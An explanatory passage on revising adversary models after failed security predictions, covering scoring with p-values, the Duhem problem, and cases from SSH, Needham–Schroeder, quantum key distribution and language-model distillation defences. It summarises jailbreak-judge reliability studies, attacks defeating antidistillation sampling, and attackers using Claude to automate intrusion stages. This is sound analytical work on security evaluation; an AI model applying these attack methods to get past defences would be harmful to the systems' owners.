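# Revising an adversary model after a wrong prediction, and reporting the original and revised scores

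## How an adversary model makes predictions and how they are scored

An adversary model, or threat model, describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, abilities and resources. Designers of ciphers, networks and machine-learning systems write one to specify which attacks their system should withstand. Analysts can also use the model to predict which systems on a list the attacker will break. When a prediction fails, the analyst can revise the model, and the revised model will usually fit the known cases better. How strongly the better fit supports the revised model depends on what the analyst changed and what they already knew when they changed it.

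No field has a separate name for this problem. Cryptographers and machine-learning security researchers have worked out how to describe an attacker, and statisticians have worked out how to evaluate a record of predictions. Philosophers of science have long argued over when it is acceptable to revise a theory after it fails.

### The parts of an adversary model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, describes an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. It places limits, such as the largest change an attacker may make to an input, under capabilities. Treating these limits separately, as a budget, is useful because an analyst can change the budget without changing anything else. The adversary model then has four parts: the goal (what counts as success), the knowledge (what the attacker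 knows about the system beforehand), the abilities (which actions the attacker can take) and the budget (how much time, money, computation or access the attacker has).

A model of a bicycle thief might include the goal of riding off with the bicycle, knowledge of the common makes of lock, the ability to use hand tools but no power tools, and a limit of two minutes before somebody comes past. This model implies that a thin cable lock will fail but a hardened steel shackle will hold. If the thief also had a battery-powered grinder, the shackle might fail too.

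Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, and attackers who alter a picture slightly to get a wrong label. In a typical case, any wrong label counted as success. The attacker knew everything about the classifier, including its internal weights and the defence built around it, except the random numbers the defence would draw during the attack. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little for a person to notice.

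Other papers divide the attacker up differently. *SoK* (2026), a review of attackers who collude, uses seven sets, with separate entries for knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses position, knowledge, goal and persistence, and orders each of these except the goal from the weakest attacker to the strongest. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) combines capability and budget, and adds the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. These differences matter little as long as the description specifies which attacks the model allows. Carlini and colleagues argue that without any description, a claim of security is either impossible or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker without limits could tamper with the classifier's weights.

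### From the model to a prediction

An adversary model allows a set of attacks, *A*. The model predicts "broken" for a system if any attack in *A* succeeds against it, and "holds" if none does. "Holds" is harder to support because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one working attack shows that a defence fails, whereas a defender must show that no attack succeeds. Analysts can seldom try every attack in *A*, so a prediction of "holds" rests partly on their judgement that the untried ones would fail.

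That judgement is often wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that papers at a 2018 machine-learning conference claimed would withstand a fully informed attacker. They defeated six completely and one partially, using only attacks available to the attacker each paper had described, so the set *A* had already contained a winning attack.

A prediction can also depend on a single number in the adversary's budget. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested a defence against distillation, the practice of training one language model on the answers of a stronger one. The defence alters the answers so that the copy learns less from them. Raising only the number of queries the attacker could make cut the damage to the copy's accuracy from about 40% to a few percent. An analyst would have predicted "holds" if they assumed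 the small budget and "broken" if they assumed the large one.

Scoring a prediction requires an outcome to compare it with and a definition of "broken" fixed beforehand. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, traced what became of 69 encryption and signature systems that entered a competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, in 2017. A system counted as broken if a known attack on its smallest version needed fewer resources than a search for the key of AES-128, a standard cipher. Every doubtful case counted as unbroken. By this rule, 21 systems had been broken by the end of the first round of review, and 12 of the remaining 48 were broken between then and November 2023. An outcome of "held" therefore needs a date, because it means only that no break was known by then.

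If real attackers break a system that an analyst predicted would survive, the break counts against the prediction, whether or not the adversary model allowed the attack. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model does not refute a defence, because the designers never claimed to resist it. That is fair to the designers, but an analyst who predicts which systems real attackers will break makes a bolder claim.

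A wrong prediction is either a missed break, where the model predicted that the system would hold but somebody broke it, or a false alarm, where the model predicted a break but the system held.

### Twelve systems

In an invented example, an analyst ranks twelve systems by the attacker strength each seems to require, from system 1, which almost anyone should be able to break, to system 12, which should fall only to the strongest attacker. If strength is measured by the resources needed for the least demanding attack that works, an adversary model is a cutoff in this ranking. The analyst's original model puts the cutoff after system 5, so it predicts that attackers will break systems 1 to 5 but not the others. The analyst later compares these predictions with the outcomes.

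| Systems | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | broken | broken | correct |
| 5 | broken | held | false alarm |
| 6 and 7 | holds | broken | missed breaks |
| 8 to 12 | holds | held | correct |

The score is the share of cases that the model predicted correctly, here 9 of 12, or 75%.

Ranking the systems in a single order is a simplification. *GAUGE* (Gupta and Rana, 2026) compares ML-KEM-768, an encryption standard meant to resist quantum computers, with the older cipher AES-192. If only computing time counts, ML-KEM-768 is slightly easier to attack. If the attacker's memory is given more than about 4.5% of the weight given to time, the order reverses. Two analysts who weight memory differently could therefore defensibly rank the same twelve systems in different orders.

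### The score and the chance baseline

A score of 75% is hard to interpret without the chance baseline, which is the score a forecaster with no information would have achieved. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported on 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were correct. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that G. K. Gilbert replied within two months that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. A high score was therefore easy to achieve, but Gilbert did not conclude that Finley had no skill. Finley had forecast 100 tornadoes and 51 had occurred, so random guessing with the same totals would have correctly forecast about two of them (100 × 51 / 2,803). Finley correctly forecast 28, which showed skill that the overall percentage had hidden.

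The same problem arises in security, because the share of systems that break differs from one group to the next. In Bernstein's data, 33 of all 69 submissions were broken by November 2023, as were 12 of the 48 that had survived the first round and 10 of the 28 that NIST chose for the second. An analyst who answered "holds" every time would have scored 52%, 75% and 64% respectively, so a score of 75% on the 48 survivors requires no knowledge of attackers. In the invented example, six of the twelve systems broke, so giving the same answer every time would score six, three fewer than the analyst's nine.

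### Two p-values for the same score

A p-value helps assess whether doing three better could easily be luck. It is the probability that a model with no predictive power would score at least as well as this one did. Calculating it requires an exact definition of "no predictive power", which statisticians call the null hypothesis, and more than one definition is possible.

The standard illustration is the tea tasting in Fisher's (1956) *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, in which a woman says she can tell whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order and knows that four are of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups from eight, so a taster with no such ability has a 1 in 70 chance of getting every cup right. In 16 of the 70, she would get three of each kind right. A result is unimpressive if chance often produces something as good or better,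 so the probability used to judge this one includes the perfect case and is 17 in 70, or 24%. Fisher also considers a design in which a coin toss settles how each cup is made, which changes the probabilities. A perfect score then has a probability of 1 in 256, and *Discovering experimental design*, Fanshawe's teaching paper on the same experiment, gives 0.035 for seven or more right out of eight.

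Both calculations can be applied to the twelve systems. Suppose first that the analyst had tossed a coin for each prediction. Each prediction would be right with probability one half, and the 4,096 (2 to the power 12) possible sequences of right and wrong would be equally likely. Nine or more predictions are right in 299 of these sequences (220 with exactly nine right, 66 with ten, 12 with eleven and 1 with all twelve), so the p-value is 299/4096 = 0.073.

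Suppose instead that the totals are fixed, so that six of the twelve systems broke and exactly five are labeled "broken" at random. There are 792 ways to choose the five. To do at least as well as the analyst did, a choice must include at least four of the six systems that broke. There are 15 × 6 = 90 ways to choose four that broke and one that held, and 6 ways to choose five that broke, so the p-value is 96/792 = 0.121.

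A random guesser averages six correct under either baseline, so the averages don't explain the gap. With the totals fixed, moving a predicted break from a system that broke to one that held creates both a false alarm and a missed break, which lowers the score by two. The score can therefore only be 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11, and some of the probability that coin tossing would give to eight and ten falls on nine instead.

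The coin-toss baseline compares the analyst with somebody guessing blindly at each system, and it gives some credit for getting the number of breaks roughly right. The fixed-totals baseline gives no credit for that and tests only whether the analyst put the labels in the right places. Either is defensible, but the analyst has to say which one they are using, preferably before the outcomes are in. With a threshold of 0.10, the same nine correct predictions pass under the coin-toss baseline and fail under the fixed-totals baseline, so an analyst who picks the baseline afterwards can choose whether the predictions pass.

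Both figures also assume randomization, which Fisher could arrange but the analyst cannot. Fisher's experimenter shuffles the cups, which guarantees the odds of 1 in 70 however much the cups differ in other ways. Some cryptographic systems are closely related. LEDAkem and LEDApkc, two entries in the NIST competition that later merged into one, were both broken by attacks estimated to take the same effort. An analyst would probably have given both systems the same label, so a single guess would have counted as two right or two wrong predictions. With related systems like these among the twelve, luck alone could produce a score of nine more often than either p-value suggests.

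### P-values and significance levels

Strictly, a significance level is a threshold, often 0.05, that the analyst fixes before seeing the data and then compares with the p-value. Many people also call the p-value itself a significance level. Greenland (2019), in *Valid P-Values Behave Exactly as They Should*, traces the double meaning to Fisher, who called the p-value a significance level in 1925, the many British texts that followed him, and later textbooks that used the term for the threshold.

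Hubbard and Bayarri (2003), in *Confusion Over Measures of Evidence (p's) Versus Errors (α's)*, explain that the p-value and the significance threshold come from rival theories of testing. Fisher used the p-value to measure the evidence against the null hypothesis in a single experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule that would not err too often over many uses, and their threshold is the rate at which the rule wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis. An analyst who gets a p-value of 0.073 and reports a 7.3% error rate has confused the two, because nobody adopted a rule with a threshold of 0.073 beforehand. A p-value of 0.073 means that a worthless model would score at least this well 7.3% of the time, not that the model has a 7.3% chance of being worthless.

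Greenland suggests translating p-values into runs of heads from a fair coin. On that scale, a p-value of 0.073 is a little less surprising than four heads in a row, and 0.121 is about as surprising as three. A threshold of 0.05 would have required ten correct predictions with the coin-toss baseline (p = 0.019) and eleven with fixed totals (p = 0.008). Nine correct predictions out of twelve is only mildly encouraging.

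### The question the example raises

The analyst's original score, from the model as it stood before anyone knew the outcomes, is nine of twelve. Readers can be sure of that if the analyst preregistered the work, which means placing the predictions and scoring rules in a dated public record before seeing the data. Any later change is post hoc, meaning that the analyst chooses it after seeing the outcomes. They might widen the model, so that it allows every attack it allowed before and some others, or narrow it, so that it allows only some of the old ones. They can then run the changed model on the same twelve systems to get a revised score, but they already know that the errors are at 5, 6 and 7.

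## Finding out what caused the wrong prediction

The analyst's errors at systems 5, 6 and 7 do not by themselves show that the adversary model is wrong. To make each prediction, the analyst also had to describe the system and judge which of the allowed attacks would succeed against it, and somebody then had to record the outcome. A mistake at any of these steps can produce an error in the table.

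The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of this problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and many physicists concluded that light could not consist of particles. Duhem replied that the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on the particles, and that physicists could have changed those instead. A failed experiment shows that at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction is false, but not which one. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out from a patient's symptoms which organ is ill, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and examine each wheel.

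Duhem thought that the problem was peculiar to physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, later philosophers have mostly held that it arises in every science. The entry gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics, proposed an eighth planet, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet near the sun, but it did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit. Blaming a background assumption was reasonable both times, and astronomers could tell the good explanation from the bad one by looking for the planet, which was a separate test.

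Security analysts can often run separate tests too, so their position is somewhat closer to the watchmaker's. In the invented example, the errors are also a clue. The adversary model is a cutoff in a ranking. Systems 6 and 7 broke, which suggests that the cutoff is too low, but system 5 survived, which suggests that it is too high. No cutoff predicts all three results correctly, so changing the adversary model alone cannot correct all the errors.

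### A wrong description of the system

In 2018 Google released a version of Android with a tool for cropping pictures. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024), researchers found in 2023 that the tool only marked the unwanted part as cropped and left the data in the file. An analyst who assumed that cropping deletes the data would have predicted that someone who received a picture could not recover a card number cropped out of it. That prediction would have been wrong, but the attacker needed only the file, so the analyst would have to correct the description of the tool and could leave the adversary model unchanged.

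Other cases are harder to classify. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, keeps data confidential, using 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Four years later Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in running time, violated that guarantee. Böhme points out that a proof covers only a model of the system and the properties that somebody thought to specify. The error may have been in the description of the system, which left out how the processor behaves, or in the adversary model, which left out an attacker who can measure time. The first diagnosis requires new predictions only for systems that run on such processors, whereas the second widens the adversary model for every system on the list.

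To check for this kind of mistake, the analyst can correct the description, keep the original adversary model word for word, and derive the prediction again. If the prediction changes from "holds" to "broken", the error in the description was enough to cause the wrong prediction. Ideally, somebody who does not know the outcome should write the corrected description, because anyone who knows it will be looking for flaws that explain it.

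### A wrongly recorded outcome

Some breaks, such as the recovery of a secret key, are easy to verify, but others depend on judgement. Researchers who study jailbreaks, attempts to make a language model give harmful answers it should refuse, usually use another AI model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared such judges with the majority votes of human raters on 596 answers. Three general-purpose models detected between 6% and 65% of the real breaks, so even the best would have recorded about a third of them as "held". A classifier trained for the task detected 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless.

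False positives can also make an attack look much better than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges against 6,642 human labels and found the judges did little better than guessing. In one comparison, the attack with the highest recorded success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's errors. The human raters saw only answers that an earlier judge had flagged, which left out plain refusals, so judges probably do better on an ordinary mix of answers.

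*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge with good overall accuracy can still mislead. Suppose an attack succeeds at a true rate *a*, and the judge catches a share *t* of the real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the failures. The expected recorded rate is then *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). In the paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet it records a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because its errors are mostly false positives on the first and mostly misses on the second. An analyst who counted a system as broken when more than half of the attacks succeeded would therefore record different outcomes for two equally weak systems.

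People who have not seen the predictions should judge the outcomes of all twelve cases again, not only the three errors. If they review only the errors, every correction turns a wrong prediction into a right one, while any prediction wrongly scored as right stays that way. The same precaution applies to a search for bugs in the scoring code.

### An overlooked attack

A prediction of "holds" can also fail because the analyst missed an attack that the adversary model allowed. Athalye and colleagues had found this in most of the defences they examined in 2018, and the problem continued despite better testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Designers had tested almost all of these with attacks meant to be tailored to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen using published techniques,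 while keeping to the adversary that each paper had described.

The analyst compares the successful attack with each part of the original adversary model. If the attack fits the stated goal, knowledge, abilities and budget, the model can stay as it is. The analyst should then try the same attack on the other systems they expected to withstand attack.

The distillation defence that Libon and colleagues tested in June 2026 failed against an overlooked attack of this kind. Savani, Trockman and colleagues designed the defence in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). It shifts the word choices of the protected model, the teacher, towards those that would make a copy, the student, worse, and it uses a stand-in student to estimate which words these are. In tests on school mathematics problems, a teacher that still answered 70% correctly produced text that left the student worse at mathematics than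 if it had never trained on that text. The paper describes its adversary only briefly, as somebody who trains a student on data that a teacher generated.

Libon and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same models, training setup and number of problems (5,231). They tested five strengths of the defence, all mild enough for the teacher to keep at least 70% accuracy. In the original evaluation, a defence at the upper end of this range lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% and the student's by about 40%.

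They first limited the attacker to as many queries as there were problems, as in the original tests, but let the attacker clean up the collected text before training on it. The clean-up required no knowledge of how the defence worked. It recovered much of the lost accuracy, and at all five strengths the student now did better than one that had never seen the teacher's text. Distributing the same number of queries differently among the problems added little. The original tests had overstated the protection because they used a weak attack. An analyst who had relied on them to predict "holds" could explain the miss without assuming a stronger adversary.

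Libon and colleagues gave the adversary more queries only after this. Doubling the number was enough for almost complete recovery at the three mildest strengths. When the adversary could also use an input option that some providers offer, larger numbers of queries allowed almost complete recovery at all five strengths.

Savani and colleagues did not specify whether the attacker may edit the text, and the attacker in their tests did not edit it, so readers can disagree about whether the clean-up stayed within the original threat model. Libon and colleagues place no limit on what attackers do on their own computers, since a provider cannot restrict it. That reading seems more sensible, but an analyst who took the tested attacker to be the whole adversary model would call the clean-up a new ability.

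The same difficulty arises in a follow-up from September 2026, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) gave the student a further round of training that rewarded correct answers. They tested three strengths of the defence. At the two weaker ones, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10% and 30%, the student ended up almost as accurate as one that had learned from an unprotected teacher. Javaheri and colleagues blame a misspecified threat model, because earlier evaluations had assumed that the attacker would stop after distillation. By Libon and colleagues' accounting, however, further training is also free local computation, which would make it an overlooked attack. The right description depends on what the analyst wrote down beforehand. If that text is vague, the analyst should report that the cause is unclear.

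### Chance

Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, because the outcome also depends on things the model leaves out, such as whether a skilled attacker took an interest in a system. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent. Over twelve cases it will make 1.2 errors on average. The probability of no errors is 0.9 to the power 12, or 0.28, so the probability of at least one is 0.72. The probability is 0.38 for exactly one error, 0.23 for exactly two, and 0.11 for three or more.

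A single miss is therefore to be expected from such a model and need not call for revision. An analyst who revised the model after every miss would change a good one in 72% of such trials. Three or more misses are more suspicious, but a good model would still produce them in about 11% of trials. If the model is right only 80% of the time, the probability of three or more misses is 44%.

These calculations only help if the analyst stated the model's expected accuracy in advance. Otherwise the analyst can always choose a figure low enough to excuse the misses. The probability also depends on how closely related the systems are. If the twelve systems formed four groups of three near-copies, and the model was right or wrong about a whole group at once, the probability of three or more errors would rise to 0.34 (1 minus 0.9 to the power 4). The three errors might then reflect a single mistake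 about one group.

A normal number of misses doesn't show that the adversary model is correct, either. If attackers broke system 6 with an ability that the model assumed they lacked, the model is wrong about that ability, even if its overall score is good.

### Why a break is stronger evidence than survival

A successful attack shows that a system can be broken, but no observation shows that a system cannot be. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that predicting something will be broken cannot be proved wrong unless the prediction has a time limit. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not refute someone who says an attacker will eventually guess it.

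A false alarm therefore has to be counted as of a deadline, and the entry may still be broken after that. An analyst who had predicted "broken" for exactly the twelve NIST entries that were broken after the first round would have had twelve false alarms at the end of that round and none by November 2023. A missed break remains an error unless the reported attack turns out not to work.

A system may also have held only because nobody tried enough times. Chouldechova and colleagues consider an attack on a language model that has a 1% chance of success on each try. A tester who tries it once will almost always record "held", but one who tries it 392 times, as in one study the paper discusses, has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. At the same odds, the system would survive 50 tries 61% of the time, and a tester would need 299 tries for a 95% chance of breaking it. These figures assume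 that every try has the same odds, which fits an automated attack better than a team of people who learn as they go. With more tries, an unreliable judge is also more likely to flag a harmless answer as a break, so a person should check any break that an automated judge reports after thousands of attempts.

For system 5, the analyst should find out who attacked it, for how long and with what resources. If no attacker used all the time and resources the adversary model allows, the false alarm still counts against the score, but it is weak evidence that the model overestimates what attackers can do.

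Herley draws a similar distinction. A successful attack will reveal that an analyst was wrong to assume attackers could not do something, but no observation will reveal that the analyst was wrong to assume they could. Therefore, once the analyst has ruled out the other explanations, a missed break can give direct grounds for widening an adversary model, while a false alarm gives only indirect grounds for narrowing one.

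## Widening the adversary model

Suppose the analyst has ruled out other explanations for the breaks at systems 6 and 7 and found that the attackers used an ability the adversary model excluded. The obvious revision is to add that ability. This widens the model, which can only change predictions from secure to broken.

### What widening does to the predictions

Let *A*′ be the widened set of attacks, which contains every attack in the original set *A* and at least one more. If the original model predicts "broken" for a system, some attack in *A* succeeds against it. That attack is also in *A*′, so the widened model predicts "broken" too. Widening the set therefore cannot change a prediction from "broken" to "holds". For example, a bicycle thief who can cut a thin cable lock with hand tools can still do so after buying a battery-powered grinder.

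Widening the adversary model can only change a prediction from "holds" to "broken", which happens when one of the added attacks works. The change corrects a missed break if somebody did break the system, and turns a correct prediction into a false alarm if the system held. Existing false alarms remain, because those predictions were already "broken". The number of correct predictions therefore rises by the number of missed breaks corrected and falls by the number of new false alarms.

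Widening an adversary model can change predictions in only one direction, provided that the analyst keeps the same descriptions of the systems and the same judgements about which attacks work. An analyst who adds one ability and removes another has not widened the model, and predictions may change in both directions.

For the twelve systems, moving the cutoff gives these results:

| Systems predicted to break | Missed breaks | False alarms | Score |
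|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (original model) | 2 | 1 | 9 of 12 |
| 1 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 of 12 |
| 1 to 7 | 0 | 1 | 11 of 12 |
| 1 to 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 of 12 |
| 1 to 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 of 12 |

Extending the predicted breaks to system 7 corrects both misses. The false alarm at system 5 remains, and no further widening can remove it. Extending them to system 8 as well lowers the score by one point, because that system held. The analyst chose system 7 after seeing the outcomes, so the revised score of 11 does not have the p-value it would have if the prediction had been made beforehand.

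The twelve known cases also don't fully determine how much to widen the adversary model. Suppose that breaking system 7 takes 1,000 hours of computation and breaking system 8 takes 50,000. Assuming an attacker budget of either 2,000 or 40,000 hours produces a score of 11, but the two budgets lead to different predictions for a new system that takes 10,000 hours to break.

Cryptographers have a good reason to choose the wider adversary model. Portmann and Renner (2021), in *Security in quantum cryptography*, point out that the less a security proof assumes about an adversary's limits, the more confident readers can be that it covers any realistic attacker. A designer who wants a guarantee loses little by overestimating the attacker, except perhaps money and convenience, but an analyst who does the same when predicting which systems will break will raise false alarms.

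### An attacker who can do anything

In the last row of the table, the attacker can break everything. This model misses no breaks, but its score is just the share of systems that broke. Of the 48 NIST entries that survived the first round, it would have predicted only 25% correctly. It also gives every system the same prediction, so it can't help anyone choose the safest one.

Reporting only the share of breaks predicted would make this model look perfect, and no later break could count against it. An analyst who widens a model after every miss and never checks the false alarms will gradually move towards this one.

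Cryptographers have widened their models many times without going that far. Each revised model accounted for the attack that prompted the change, but only some led to new predictions.

### A dishonest participant in the Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties on a network confirm each other's identity. In its public-key version, Alice sends Bob a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read it. Bob sends it back with a random number of his own, both encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Only Alice could have read that number, so Bob concludes he is talking to her.

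The designers considered an outsider who could intercept and alter messages, but assumed that the participants were honest. In 1995 Gavin Lowe described an attack by a participant. Alice starts an ordinary session with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie re-encrypts her opening message for Bob and sends it to him, posing as Alice. He cannot read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Charlie's own, decrypts it and sends Charlie the number it contains. Charlie can then use that number to complete the exchange with Bob as Alice. If Bob is a bank, Charlie can order a transfer out of Alice's account (Bella and Bistarelli, 2003, *Soft Constraint Programming to Analysing Security Protocols*).

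To account for Lowe's attack, an analyst who had trusted the participants had to widen the adversary model in 1995 to include a legitimate participant who breaks the rules. Bella and Bistarelli place the attack within a threat model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao had published in 1983, so an analyst who had already adopted that model did not need to widen it and had instead overlooked an attack it allowed.

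Dolev and Yao treat any number of colluding attackers as one. Bella and Bistarelli then widened the model further by allowing many attackers who each act only for themselves, and this led them to a new attack. During Lowe's attack, Bob learns Alice's random number, which she meant only for Charlie. If Alice is also a bank, Bob can pose as Charlie and take money from Charlie's account.

The wider model therefore produced something new. But Bob can retaliate only after Charlie has attacked, and everybody already knew the protocol was broken, so the result would not change any entry on a list of systems marked "broken" or "holds".

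### Encrypted messages that arrive in pieces

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. After researchers found weaknesses in its encryption, *Breaking and provably repairing the SSH authenticated encryption scheme* (Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre, 2002) proposed several fixes and proved that the modified versions were secure, even against an attacker who can submit altered messages for decryption. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2003) wrote in a draft internet standard that software with their changes would "provably resist" such attacks.

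The attacker in the proof submits complete encrypted messages and sees a single kind of error. Real SSH software receives data in pieces. Each packet starts with an encrypted length field, which the receiver has to decrypt to know how much data to wait for. It has to do this before it can check the packet's authentication tag, which shows whether anybody has altered the contents.

In 2009 Albrecht, Paterson and Watson turned this into an attack in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*. The attacker captures an encrypted block and resends it as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts the block and treats its first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends random data, one block at a time, until the receiver reports a bad tag. The amount of data sent reveals the length. In the encryption mode SSH normally used, decryption combines each block with the encrypted block before it.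 The attacker can see the encrypted blocks that preceded the target in its old and new positions, and so can convert the length into 32 bits of the original message.

Against the bare design, the attack always works but needs about 2²⁷ blocks (134 million) on average. OpenSSH, by far the most common SSH software at the time, rejected implausible lengths, which cut the probability of recovering 32 bits to about 2⁻¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. A variant that used differences in OpenSSH's error responses recovered 14 bits with probability 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. Every attempt ends the connection, so a practical attacker would need a program that keeps reconnecting and sending the same secret. In tests against unmodified software, Albrecht and colleagues succeeded several times with the 14-bit attack but never with the 32-bit attack in the time they had.

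The new attack recovered unknown text, whereas earlier attacks revealed only which of two chosen messages somebody had sent. The OpenSSH developers, who had not received the technical details, thought the new attack was much like the weakness known since 2002.

Bellare and colleagues had proved four modified versions secure. Albrecht and colleagues concluded that one of them would be vulnerable to the new attack if someone added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way, and that the other three would resist it. If each proof counts as a prediction that the version would hold, one of the four predictions was wrong.

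*Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) widened the model by letting the attacker deliver data in pieces of any size and distinguish three kinds of error. It also corrected the model's description of SSH by adding the length field.

Paterson and Watson then proved that counter mode, one of the three resistant versions, was secure against the stronger attacker. Their proof gave an old prediction better support but did not add a new one. It was also somewhat less general, because it applied only to OpenSSH.

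Albrecht and colleagues had warned in 2009 that giving every error the same message might not be enough, because the steps of decryption take different amounts of time. In 2016 Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues, in *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, found an attack that used such timing differences on versions of OpenSSH patched against the original attack. They also extended a later model of attackers who send fragments, and proved that three newer ways of encrypting SSH traffic keep messages secret and intact. Researchers had not seriously examined these three for SSH before, so the proofs were predictions about new cases.

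Seven years later, *Terrapin Attack* (2023) described a way to break the integrity of an SSH connection. The model had grown to include fragments and error messages, but the 2016 proofs concerned encrypted packets. This attack starts during the opening handshake, before encryption begins. According to *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (2026), the attacker inserts a message that the receiver ignores but still counts. The attacker can then delete the first encrypted message, because the next one carries the number that the receiver expects.

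### An eavesdropper who measures later

Quantum key distribution lets two parties create a shared secret key by exchanging quantum signals, usually single photons. An eavesdropper can interact with the signals and keep a quantum system that carries some information about the key. She has to measure that system to learn anything from it, and one measurement can destroy information that another would have revealed.

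Early security proofs restricted the adversary heavily. In some, as Portmann and Renner recount, she had to treat every signal the same way and could store only ordinary data. From 1996, proofs allowed her any operation on the signals but still relied on a weak definition of secrecy. A key counted as secret if her "accessible information", the most she could learn about the key from any measurement, was close to zero. *Assumptions in Quantum Cryptography* (2015) explains that this definition assumes her measurement does not depend on anything she learns later, when the parties use the key.

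*Locking of accessible information and implications for the security of quantum cryptography*, by König, Renner and colleagues, gives an example of a key that meets the definition but is unsafe to use. Portmann and Renner put the accessible information for an *n*-bit key at no more than 2^(−0.18*n*), or 2⁻¹⁸⁰ for 1,000 bits. Yet an eavesdropper who knows every bit except the last can choose a measurement that reveals the last one with certainty.

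She could learn those bits in ordinary use. Suppose the parties encrypt a message by combining each of its bits with one bit of the key, and she already knows all the message except its last bit. She can work out all but one of the key bits by comparing the part she knows with its encrypted version. She then measures her quantum system to get the last key bit and uses it to decrypt the last bit of the message.

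A stronger definition, which Renner and others introduced in 2005, allows the adversary to store the quantum system and decide later how to measure it. The definition requires the key to be as good as a perfect one, except with very small probability, whatever the parties use it for.

This widening changed few predictions about existing protocols. König and colleagues note that some security proofs already met the stronger definition and others needed only easy changes. The unsafe key was a mathematical construction, so nobody had broken a working system. The new definition supported a further prediction, that a key meeting it will remain safe when combined with other secure protocols. Portmann and Renner also show that the old definition fails only if the eavesdropper has quantum memory, which lets her postpone her measurement.

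The revised adversary model, which changed how the eavesdropper measures, did not predict how people would attack real equipment. In one kind of attack, researchers took control of photon detectors by shining bright laser light into them. Standard security proofs assume that the devices work exactly as intended, and the revised model kept that assumption.

### Counting an attacker's techniques

Security teams often describe an attacker by listing which techniques the attacker uses from MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue. A long list has traditionally suggested a capable attacker. In *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares the catalogue with 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the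 most skilled used about 20.

The full report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also compares the number of techniques with the risk score Anthropic gave each account. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in risk scores (0.27 squared). The attacker behind a 2025 espionage campaign received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk attackers used more than 30.

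An adversary model that allows an unskilled attacker only a handful of techniques therefore looks too narrow for attackers who use AI. It is harder to say how much to widen it, because Anthropic selected accounts with enough detail to classify and had no comparison group of attackers without AI. The data also show what people used Claude for but not which targets withstood the attacks, so nobody can count the false alarms that a wider model would produce.

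According to Guru and colleagues, the espionage attacker stood out by building software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. ATT&CK has no entry for this ability, so adding more ATT&CK techniques to the adversary model would not capture it. Attackers who use AI to move between computers inside a network currently have above-average risk scores too (56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts). But Guru and colleagues expect such techniques to become common, and they expect software like the espionage attacker's to then be a better sign of a dangerous attacker.

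That is a new prediction, and later cases could show it to be wrong. Counting the networks that attackers broke into would be a better test than Anthropic's risk score, which includes how much the AI contributed. An attacker who hands most of the work to Claude will score highly partly for that reason.

### How fast AI attackers improve

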